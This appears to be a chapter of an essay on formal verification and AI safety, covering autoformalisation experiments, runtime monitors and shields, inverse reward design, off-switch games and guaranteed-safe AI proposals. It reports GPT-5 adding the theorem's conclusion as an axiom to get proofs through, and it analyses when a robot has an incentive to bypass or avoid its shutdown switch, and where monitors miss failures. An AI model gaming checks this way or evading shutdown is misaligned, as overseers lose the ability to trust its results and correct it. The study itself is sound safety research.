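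The results were worse when Kim and colleagues split the work into two stages and told the models to leave the translation unchanged while proving. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of about 900 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases they classified, the added axiom was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the translation in the second stage, but made its mistakes in the first.

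In one problem, a premise was about winning at a place and the conclusion was about winning at an event, with no rule connecting the two. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning included a remark that this reading would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, found no proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It still answered "uncertain", apparently because the axiom was not legitimate.

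GPT-5's additions are easy to detect, because a simple program can compare the axioms before and after the proof. Finding DeepSeek-R1's mistakes requires comparing the Lean with the English. Kim and colleagues used another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, for this, and it sometimes failed. It missed, for example, that DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The finding that gaming is rare in a single pass therefore depends on a judge known to overlook errors. Both models are also old, and newer ones may behave better or make mistakes that are harder to detect.

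### Specifications for real software

Logic problems state all their premises, but bug reports are often vague. Ma and colleagues tested specification-writing on 500 real bug reports from open-source Python software. One report complained that a plotting program cut off part of a histogram. The program has to compute the smallest box that contains every point of the drawing. If the specification required only that the box contain every point, an enormous box would satisfy it, just as an empty list satisfies a specification that requires only that the list be in order. Ma and colleagues' specification also requires that each side of the box touch a point.

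An AI pipeline wrote these reference specifications with access to the correct repair and its tests. Ma and colleagues then gave the bug reports to Claude Opus 4.8 under different conditions, using three verification tools.

| Result for Claude Opus 4.8 | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs repaired, no specification | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Bugs repaired, model writes its own specification | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
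| Bugs repaired, reference specification supplied | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Model's own specifications that pass an audit | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |

"Repaired" here means the program passed the hidden tests. Writing its own specification did not help the model, but receiving a good one did. Some of the benefit came from learning which part of the program to change. With that information alone, the model repaired 88.2%.

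The audit in the last row was a separate experiment, in which the model wrote specifications without repairing the software. Three AI auditors tried to find faults in each specification. They checked that it covered every input the software should handle, accepted correct programs, rejected faulty ones, made only true assumptions about the surrounding code, and covered everything the bug report asked for. Failures of the last kind were by far the most common, at 42.5% on average. The specifications were mostly right about the functions they described but left out others that also had to change.

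For this model, writing the specification seems to be about as hard as writing the code. In the table, an average of 85% of repairs succeeded, compared with 56% of specifications. But the repairs only had to pass a fixed set of tests, while auditors searched the specifications for faults. When Ma and colleagues had auditors search the repairs for faults too, only 58.2% survived. The comparison is rough because the two audits were not the same.

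A faulty specification doesn't always lead to a faulty program. In the experiment where the model wrote both, the specification failed the audit for 92% of the bugs the model did not repair, but also for about half of those it did. When it repaired a bug despite a faulty specification, the model presumably relied on its own understanding of the report for whatever the specification left out.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language. As a substitute for the intention, they use the bug report, the tests and the repair that the software's developers accepted. This is reasonable for a bug that somebody has already fixed, but a new task has no accepted repair to compare with, so the auditors would have less evidence for their verdicts.

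### Erdős problem 124

Smith thought the relation between model and world caused relatively few problems in mathematics, because mathematics is already about abstract structures. Even there, a formal statement can differ from the question people meant to ask. In late 2025, Aristotle, an AI system that searches for Lean proofs, proved a statement known as problem 124 in a collection of Paul Erdős's questions. The statement was reportedly easier than the question mathematicians had in mind.

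The problem is about adding up powers of different numbers. Take 3, 4 and 7, which satisfy the condition that

1/(3 − 1) + 1/(4 − 1) + 1/(7 − 1) = 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1

The general condition is that this sum is at least 1. Can we write every sufficiently large whole number as a sum of powers of 3, 4 and 7, using each power at most once?

In the easier version, 1 counts as a power of each number, because 3⁰ = 4⁰ = 7⁰ = 1. The available powers, in order, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. If the powers used so far can make every number up to their total T, and the next power N is at most T + 1, then adding N lets us make every number up to T + N. So we only need to show that N never exceeds T + 1.

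For each base d, let dᵉ be the first power not yet used. It is at least N, and the smaller powers of d add up to

1 + d + … + dᵉ⁻¹ = (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (N − 1)/(d − 1)

Summing over all the bases gives T ≥ N − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. This completes the proof, which holds for every whole number, not just large ones.

The harder version excludes the 1s and requires that the bases have no common factor. Each base then contributes 1 less to T, so with three bases we know only that T ≥ N − 4, and the argument fails. Some small numbers, such as 5, can no longer be made with bases 3, 4 and 7, and the question is whether such gaps eventually stop.

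A proof checker can't detect the difference, since both versions are legitimate questions. Comparing the Lean statement with the English may not help either, because the easier wording apparently existed in English before the translation. A reader would have to know why mathematicians found the question interesting, or be suspicious that an Erdős problem had such a short solution.

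## Can an agent be built to cope with false assumptions or a wrong objective?

Designers can prepare for being wrong, even though they can't prove that a specification expresses what people want and can't inspect every house where a robot will work. Runtime monitors and shields are meant to limit the damage when an assumption is false, and an agent that is uncertain about its objective may let people correct it.

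### Deriving a check from a proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) monitors whether the world still behaves like the model used to prove the system safe. Monitoring the requirement ψ itself would be simplest, but by the time ψ is false, the harm has already happened.

Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank can hold m litres and now contains x. A controller measures the level at least once every ε seconds and sets the flow f in litres per second, where a negative flow drains the tank. The verified model allows any flow within these limits:

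−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

Even if the next measurement comes as late as possible, the tank won't have overflowed by then. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the tank, and a valve in the real tank could stick.

To work out what to check, Mitsch and Platzer have a theorem prover try to show that the model can explain any change from one measurement to the next. This isn't true of every change, so the attempt fails, but the prover reduces the claim to a few arithmetic conditions on the measurements. If the new level is x⁺ and t seconds have passed, the flow must have been within the limits above, t must be at most ε, neither level may be negative, and

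x⁺ = x + f·t

If the measurements meet these conditions, this step fits the model and the safety proof covers it. The prover does the hard reasoning in advance, so the monitor only does a little arithmetic while the tank is running.

Mitsch and Platzer derive three monitors in this way. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and contains 94, and the controller measures every ten seconds, so the highest permitted flow is 0.6 litres per second. The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves, and would reject 0.8. The prediction monitor also allows for a limited error in the model. If the real flow may exceed the chosen one by up to 0.2, this monitor rejects even 0.5, because the level could reach 101 litres. It accepts 0.3, which leads to 99 at most. At the next measurement, the model monitor compares the real level with the predicted one. For a flow of 0.3 the model predicts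 97 litres, so a reading of 98.5 shows that something is wrong while the tank is still safe.

When a check fails, a fallback controller with its own safety proof takes over, for instance by draining the tank at the full rate. The equation above would trigger the fallback at every slight sensor error, so engineers have to include normal errors in the model and redo the safety proof. If checks still fail often, Mitsch and Platzer advise revising the model.

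The prediction monitor also relies on an assumption, which is that the model's error stays within a stated bound. If a burst pipe adds a litre per second, a command of 0.3 takes the tank to 107 litres before the next measurement. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if the real system can differ from the model without limit. Their method replaces the assumption that the model is exact with the weaker one that its error is bounded.

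A monitor is also a program, and a compiler could mistranslate it. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs from the model to the code that runs on the machine, and tried the result on ordinary robot hardware. The main remaining assumption is that the model describes the physical environment faithfully, and the monitors check this during operation.

### What a monitor can miss

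On the two-square floor, a monitor would catch the least harmful failure and miss two worse ones. If weak suction leaves a square dirty, the next sensor reading contradicts the model, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the sensor is stuck on "clean", every reading fits a floor that was clean from the start. If the sensor registers an earring as dirt, its reading changes from "dirty" to "clean" when the robot sucks up the earring, as the model predicts. The monitor raises no alarm in the last two cases because it depends on the same sensor as the robot.

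*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that not every verified property can be monitored during operation. A monitor is valid only if the system correctly translates physical states and the internal states of neural networks into the symbols the monitor reads, such as "this square is dirty". The paper suggests that large AI models could help draft monitoring rules from written requirements. Someone would then have to check that the rules express the requirements, which is the problem of autoformalisation again.

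Even when a monitor can detect a violation, it may do so too late to prevent harm. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If its monitor first detects a stationary obstacle when it is 30 metres ahead, full braking is still the best choice, but the car hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that a fallback can recover from a violation if the action that caused it had no permanent physical effect. For example, the monitor can discard a wrong command that has not yet reached the motors.

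### Shields for agents that learn

An agent that learns by trial and error will try unsafe actions unless something stops it. A shield is a program that blocks such actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses.

To decide which actions are safe, the shield has to look ahead. Suppose a vacuum robot is driving towards a staircase. Its speed is the number of squares it moves per step, and it can change its speed by at most one at the start of each step. Its speed is now two, and there are three free squares in front of it. If it speeds up to three, it ends this step just short of the stairs, but in the next step it must move at least two squares and falls. If it keeps its speed, it has one free square left and can still brake in time. The shield must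 therefore forbid speeding up now, although the robot would not fall until the next step.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state as one from which the agent has a strategy for staying in safe states forever, whatever the environment does. Finding these states means solving a game against the environment, much as in reactive synthesis, and this requires a description of how the environment can respond. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* assumes that someone has built a simplified description of this kind. If the description assumes a dry floor and the floor is wet, a robot that obeys its shield can still fall down the stairs.

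Recent tools make shields easier to build in simulation. With *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single command generates the model from the program that simulates a small grid world, so the user doesn't have to write or inspect it. The tool computes the shield once, before training. In one of the two test worlds, the agent has to cross slippery ground without touching lava. In the other, it has to escape an adversary, and the shield is designed for the case where the adversary always makes the worst move for the agent. The model can be accurate in these worlds because the environment is itself a program, whereas no command can generate an accurate model of a family's house.

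The shield's own specification can be wrong. A shield against falling down the stairs does not protect the earring. A shield can also do harm by blocking a useful action. The A320's braking logic at Warsaw was in effect a shield, and it blocked the spoilers and reversers when the pilots needed them.

### Learning under a verified model

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combined ModelPlex monitors with a learning agent. At each step, their algorithm checks whether what just happened fits the verified model. If it does, the agent may choose only among the actions that the proof allows. If it doesn't, the agent may choose any action, because rules derived from a wrong model may be wrong too. This is nearly the opposite of handing control to a fallback, and it seems sensible only where nobody has a fallback that works outside the model.

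They proved that the agent stays safe throughout its training if the model is accurate, and tested the method on a simulated cruise control, in which a car following another can brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed. After training, they ran the learned behaviour from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those from which even full braking would end in a crash. In a further test, they added random disturbances to the distance between the cars, with a 5% probability, that the model did not allow for.

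| After 100,000 training steps | Crashes | Loses the car ahead | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model, ordinary learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Disturbances, with monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Disturbances, ordinary learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented every crash when the model was accurate and nearly all when it was slightly wrong. But in 96% of the starting states, the monitored car fell so far behind that it lost the other car. Fulton and Platzer write that their method led to fewer such cases than ordinary learning, but their table shows more than five times as many. The only requirement was that the cars not collide, which a car can easily satisfy by dropping back.

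The monitored car followed steadily more than six times as often as the ordinary one, which suggests that the restrictions also helped it to learn. I would not read much into the ratio, because both numbers are small and the ordinary car performed very poorly, crashing from 82% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary. When they raised the disturbance from 5% to 50%, the number of crashing states rose from 3 to 41. A variant that rewards the agent for returning to situations the model describes reduced the number to 34.

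### The written reward as evidence

Monitors and shields don't help if the objective is wrong. The vacuum robot that dumps its dirt, for example, may violate no assumption. One remedy is to design the robot to treat its reward as possibly wrong.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence of the reward the designer had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains the main assumption, that designers tend to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment where they train the robot. For each of many possible true rewards, the robot estimates how likely the designer would have been to write the reward it was given.

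Suppose the designer takes away one point for each move and tests the robot in a house with wooden floors. If driving on wood did damage, the designer would probably have noticed and added a penalty, so the robot can conclude that wood is harmless. Now the robot moves to a house where a half-finished jigsaw lies on its route. The written reward doesn't mention jigsaws, but the test house had none, so the robot can't infer anything from the omission. Driving over the jigsaw might deserve a penalty of 10 points, a reward of 10 or neither.

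If the robot considers these three possibilities equally likely, and driving across saves four moves, it expects to gain 4 points on average. A robot that maximises its average reward therefore drives over the jigsaw, as it would if it had no doubts. Uncertainty changes what the robot does only if the robot is cautious. Driving across could lose it 6 points, so a robot that guards against the worst case takes the longer route. In *Inverse Reward Design*, the robot accordingly plans to avoid states whose reward is very uncertain.

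*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that in the original experiments this method reduced reward hacking and made agents avoid risks in unfamiliar situations. The survey adds that the system can ask the designer about the states where it is most uncertain. Asking would help a household robot, because nearly every house contains something the test house did not, and a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would leave much of the house uncleaned.

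The method fails if its assumption about the designer is false. If the robot could already dump dirt during training and the designer kept the reward anyway, the robot would take this as evidence that dumping is fine. The robot also has to notice when something is new. *Active Inverse Reward Design* calculates rewards from a list of features chosen in advance, and if "jigsaw" isn't on the list, the robot may mistake a jigsaw for floor.

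### The off-switch game

Asking the designer helps only if the robot acts on the answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot has an incentive to let a person overrule it. A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve anything once it is off. In the game, the robot aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

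Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, the robot's choices compare as follows.

| Choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

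Deferring is best because the person stops the robot exactly when acting would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always chooses rightly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The result depends on the link between the person's decision and the action's value. If the switch blocked one action in ten at random, deferring would be worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, less than the 2 expected from acting, so the robot would do better to act.

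People are somewhere in between. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the person is wrong more often than that, the robot has a reason to bypass the switch. More generally, if the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and p is above one half, the robot defers when e is less than 1 − p, which means the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good won't defer to someone who errs 2% of the time.

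Sometimes an agent should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also model a person who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake, which favours deferring in important cases. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes that model of human error as unrealistic and derives the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of errors. That choice depends on only five statistics.

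The remedy is therefore also a theorem of the form "if φ then ψ", where ψ is that the robot leaves its switch alone and φ includes the assumption that people judge well enough. Designers can't avoid the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many options. They also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about the objective only from the person at the switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

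### Misleading answers

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses the example of Rob, an AI assistant that is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable, since there is a 90% chance that she wants the hotel, and it is then worth 45 on average. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking and then obeying her is worth

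0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 when ε exceeds about 1.2%. Alice might mishear the question, lie or deceive herself. Asking does no harm if Rob may decide for itself after hearing her answer, but at an error rate of 2% it would book the hotel whatever she said, so an agent can want to learn from someone without being willing to obey them.

Neth also argues that an agent may not want to learn. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. A realistic agent should also expect to deviate from those rules sometimes, because following them exactly is computationally intractable.

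One reply is that Rob is right not to ask, since a refusal from Alice would more likely be a mistake than a real preference. Neth accepts this if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the reason for making robots uncertain about their objective was that nobody could write down the right one, and writing down the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard.

Another reply is that failures to defer would be rare. Neth answers that a single one could be irreversible, as when an AI system confident of its plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. The numbers in the hotel example don't carry over directly to that case. Rob's threshold is low because a bad booking does Alice little harm. Suppose instead that a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01. Acting is then worth −0.1 on average, and deferring to someone who is wrong with probability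 e is worth 9.9 − 19.9e, so the robot defers if e is less than about a half. High stakes favour deferring, provided the robot has estimated them correctly. Neth's worry about strange initial beliefs therefore seems more serious than the worry about occasional misleading answers.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) relax some of the original assumptions. They consider several kinds of imperfect human reasoning and find that the AI system still leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. They also include the cost of communicating. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −10, a cost above 4 points would make it better for the system to act without asking, even if the person never erred.

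*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that an observed action may fit more than one goal. For example, someone who wants tea might have to start by filling the kettle, while someone who wants coffee is equally likely to fill the kettle or grind the beans first. If a robot initially considers tea and coffee equally likely, seeing the person fill the kettle can make it only two-thirds sure of tea. Making the person more rational doesn't raise this limit. The paper proposes that people choose actions that inform the robot, and that the robot interpret them accordingly. If coffee drinkers always grind the beans first, then filling the kettle first means tea. But this relies on people knowing that they are teaching the robot.

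### Errors the robot cannot doubt

In the off-switch game, the robot is uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when a programmer has made a mistake in the reward function itself. ("CIRL" stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the broader framework behind the off-switch game.)

In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, while a cautious one is worth 1. The person knows which value is right and can tell the robot what to do. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Because both values exceed 1, the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says. More information makes the error worse, because evidence that the true value is −50 convinces the robot that it is 54.

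In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky action is harmful. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot calculates that shutting down would be a loss.

If the programmer hard-codes the robot to obey the switch, the person can order the cautious action and then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. Working robots then score 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot that can avoid the place where the switch works has an incentive to do so. A large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too, so they achieve nothing. If the reward exactly offsets what the robot would lose by shutting down, the robot will still avoid the switch whenever doing so brings the slightest benefit, such as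 spare parts from the switch itself.

A defender of the off-switch game could reply that the robot should also be uncertain about whether its code contains errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, and list wrong models as a topic for future work. Carey answers that no robot can reason about everything that might be wrong with it. For instance, a robot could check its model by testing how well it predicts what people do. But if it can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, it may treat the two as the same action and predict people's choices perfectly, then choose the bad one itself.

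*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, an AI system can act or ask. The system's incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned, not from uncertainty its designers built in. This may suit today's trained systems better, but Carey's objection still applies if the learned rewards are wrong.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module that can overrule the rest of the system and is simple enough to verify. The system must also have no incentive to remove or evade it, even if its reward and beliefs contain serious errors. Carey thinks this is feasible. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves three theorems that suggest it will be difficult. Agents that meet some apparently harmless conditions will often try to stop their shutdown button from being pressed, or try to get it pressed, even to their own detriment.

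It would probably be easy to prove that the module cuts the power whenever somebody presses the button. But the theorem would also hold for a robot that keeps everyone away from the button, just as the robot parked in the doorway satisfied its specification without cleaning.

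## Could proofs about AI in the physical world make it safe?

A proof about a shutdown button would be more useful if it also covered the robot's surroundings, including the people trying to reach the button. Some researchers want proofs that extend this far. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to prove that the systems are safe, or at least prove a limit on how likely the systems are to cause harm. Russell and Tegmark, who had also worked on the 2015 agenda, are among the paper's 17 co-authors. ARIA, the British research agency that employed Dalrymple, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop such methods.

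### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the modelled world and, if so, issues a certificate that others can check.

The result is again a theorem of the form "if φ then ψ", where φ is the assumption that the world behaves as the model describes and ψ is the safety specification.

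The AI system can remain a neural network that nobody understands, because its outputs reach the world only after the verifier has approved them. If a network plans a vacuum robot's route, for example, the verifier can check whether the route leads down the stairs in a model of the house without analyzing why the network chose it. This avoids much of the difficulty of proving things about networks directly, but the verifier can catch this error only if the model includes the stairs.

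Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. For world models, the lowest level has no world model and leaves the assumptions hidden in the training data. Higher levels include models that human experts have audited and models derived from the laws of physics. The highest level also has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. "Whenever the dirt sensor reads 'dirty', the robot sucks" is roughly this kind of guarantee, though it doesn't ensure that the floor will be clean.

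### Allowing for errors in the model

The model will sometimes be wrong, and one response is to include that possibility in the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, given that it has been right so far. A system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step independently has a one in a thousand chance (ε) of being unsafe, the chance that every step is safe is about 90% over 100 steps but only about 37% over 1,000. A robot that makes one decision per second takes 86,400 steps in a day. To be 99% sure of a safe day, ε would have to be below about one in 8.6 million.

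Somebody has to estimate ε, because the proof doesn't supply it. The estimate usually comes from past experience, but Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that powerful AI is likely to create situations without precedent. They suggest approving a system for a limited period, which keeps n small, and using runtime monitors and a backup system in case the model is wrong.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate, so they propose specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. For example, a proof might assume only that people in a house move at up to 2 metres per second, in any direction. A robot that needs half a second and 10 centimetres to stop will then never be moving when it touches someone, provided it starts braking whenever a person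 comes within 1.1 metres. The proof doesn't need to predict where people will go, but the robot will hardly move in a crowded kitchen, and a running child can exceed the assumed speed.

### Allowing for errors in the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest requiring a system to satisfy many candidate specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. They suggest using AI tools to criticise a draft specification or find cases where two drafts disagree. Such tools can also introduce errors. Kim and colleagues, for example, found valid proofs that rested on mistranslated statements.

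Another suggestion is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each component. Nobody can define which images show a pedestrian, but it is fairly easy to define what it means for a car not to hit one. This answers the problem of the handwritten digits. It makes ψ easier to write but φ harder, because the proof now has to connect the camera images to the people in the road.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to seek more. That would rule out "collect as much dirt as possible" but not "collect at least 500 units", which a robot can satisfy only by dumping dirt and collecting it again. Considering many specifications doesn't help either if they all omit the same thing. They acknowledge that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable when a capable system optimises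 for it.

### "The only path"

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly every intellectual task.

In their plan, neural networks discover useful knowledge and methods, and other AI tools convert these into ordinary programs that come with proofs. Secure hardware runs a program only if it has a valid proof. Devices such as drones and laboratory machines check that an action complies with formal rules before carrying it out. People have to understand the rules and the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of code, but not the proofs.

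Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that AI safety requires proof. Under the theorem, any statement that is true in every world satisfying certain axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a system has no proof of safety, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable and malicious AGI will find it.

This works for a finite machine that somebody has described completely, where we could in principle check every state, as in the table for the two-square floor. It doesn't work as well for a house. If φ omits the assumption that clean squares stay clean, we cannot prove that the floor stays clean. The theorem then implies that there is a possible world in which the floor gets dirty again, but that may not be the world the robot's owner lives in. We may lack a proof only because the designer left something out of the description.

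A proof shows only what is impossible in the world it models, so Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what is provably impossible" may not hold in the physical world. The attack on protected Wi-Fi, for example, succeeded without contradicting either of the proofs about it.

One of their own examples shows the problem with ψ. They report that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years. A proof that the missiles could be launched only with the right code would have been valid that whole time.

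Even so, a proof would remove many of the weaknesses an attacker could use. Tegmark and Omohundro list precise models of hardware, tamper detection and trustworthy sensors as unsolved problems, so their claim is mostly about what people should try to build.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach in the near term. He writes that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that for most serious threats we have neither precise enough rules for the physical world nor enough data about its present state.

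Dickson uses the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars as an example of what verification does today. Engineers checked that the rover's software would not fail from its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

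Self-driving cars are another of his examples. Their makers have strong commercial reasons to offer a proof that a car won't crash, but none does. The difficulty of producing proofs doesn't seem to be the only reason. AI agents can now write verified software such as lean-zip, which suggests that proofs are getting much easier to produce, but that doesn't make the description of the road used in a proof more accurate.

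Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right, and it is a good reason to write down φ even if nobody can prove ψ from it.

They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate enough models are possible. This is less convincing, because a defender needs a model good enough to exclude every plan that would work, while an attacker has to predict the results of only one. The attacker's knowledge might also be buried in a neural network where nobody could audit it.

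Other defenders say that Dickson misdescribes the proposal when he writes that its advocates mostly hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe answers that a specification can allow some probability of harm, so the aim is a known limit on the risk. Martinez Suñe is right about Dalrymple and colleagues, but Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro fairly well.

A limit above zero can still be very useful. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory helped reduce the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Dickson would presumably accept this, since he describes structural engineers' models as sources of estimates. So the disagreement is about whether anyone can prove a limit on the risk from AI, or only estimate it.

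### The DNA synthesis machine

A DNA synthesis machine makes DNA from a sequence of letters that a customer supplies. Both proposals use it as an example because some sequences could help somebody make a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro want such machines to operate only with a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI system that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a cautious limit.

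Dickson objects that the only precise way to predict what a new virus does to a person is to simulate the virus and the person for years. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single cell much simpler than a human one. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

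A reader replied to Dickson that this is a straw man because the actual proposal is to check narrower questions, and pointed to another passage in the paper about machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. But Dalrymple and colleagues make both claims, which need very different assumptions.

| Claim about the machine | What φ has to include |
|---|---|
| It never makes a sequence that matches a fixed list | The program, the processor and the machine's parts work as described |
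| For every sequence it makes, the risk of harm is below a stated limit | All of the above, and a model of how any sequence could affect people's health |

The first claim is mostly about software. A program compares each order with the list and blocks every match, and proving that it does so should be easier than proving a compiler correct. The theorem would be useful, but it would not cover harmful sequences missing from the list.

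Dickson's objection largely succeeds against the second claim. Allowing some probability of harm doesn't avoid the objection, because a proven limit on the risk from an unfamiliar sequence still depends on a model that relates sequences to disease. He overstates what the model has to contain, since a cautious limit doesn't require simulating every cell. But somebody would have to show that the limit is cautious, and biologists don't know enough to do that for every sequence.

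The designers could instead allow only sequences that experts have already judged harmless. This needs no theory of disease, and it is the kind of conservative specification that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend where an exact one is too difficult. The machine would reject nearly every new sequence, making it much less useful for research, and the proof would still depend on the experts' judgement.

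The same choice is more extreme for chatbots, because the effect of an answer depends on what its reader does with it. If the model allows every possible reaction, almost any answer could lead to harm, so only a chatbot that never answers would pass. If the model excludes some reactions, readers may still react in those ways. Ammann (2025), one of the 17 authors, defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, partly as a way to use AI systems that may be too good at exploiting human psychology for people to deal with directly. A commenter on her post asks how anyone would write a specification against such exploitation, or a model that safely covers human psychology. Another comment calls the claim that such models are feasible "risible".

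### Proofs about software

Many critics support a narrower use of proofs. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. A commenter on Ammann's post who doubts most of the plan thinks AI could help improve the "sorry state of software security". Tegmark and Omohundro also recommend starting with software, because its requirements are easier to write.

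Software is a better subject for proof than biology because people designed it. A processor's manual lists its instructions, and manufacturers try to build chips that match the manual. An AI agent that works only through a computer also has to use interfaces that somebody defined, such as commands to read or delete a file, so we can prove that its software never carries out a delete command without approval.

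φ still partly involves the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In one such attack, Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. The requirement can be wrong too. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials.

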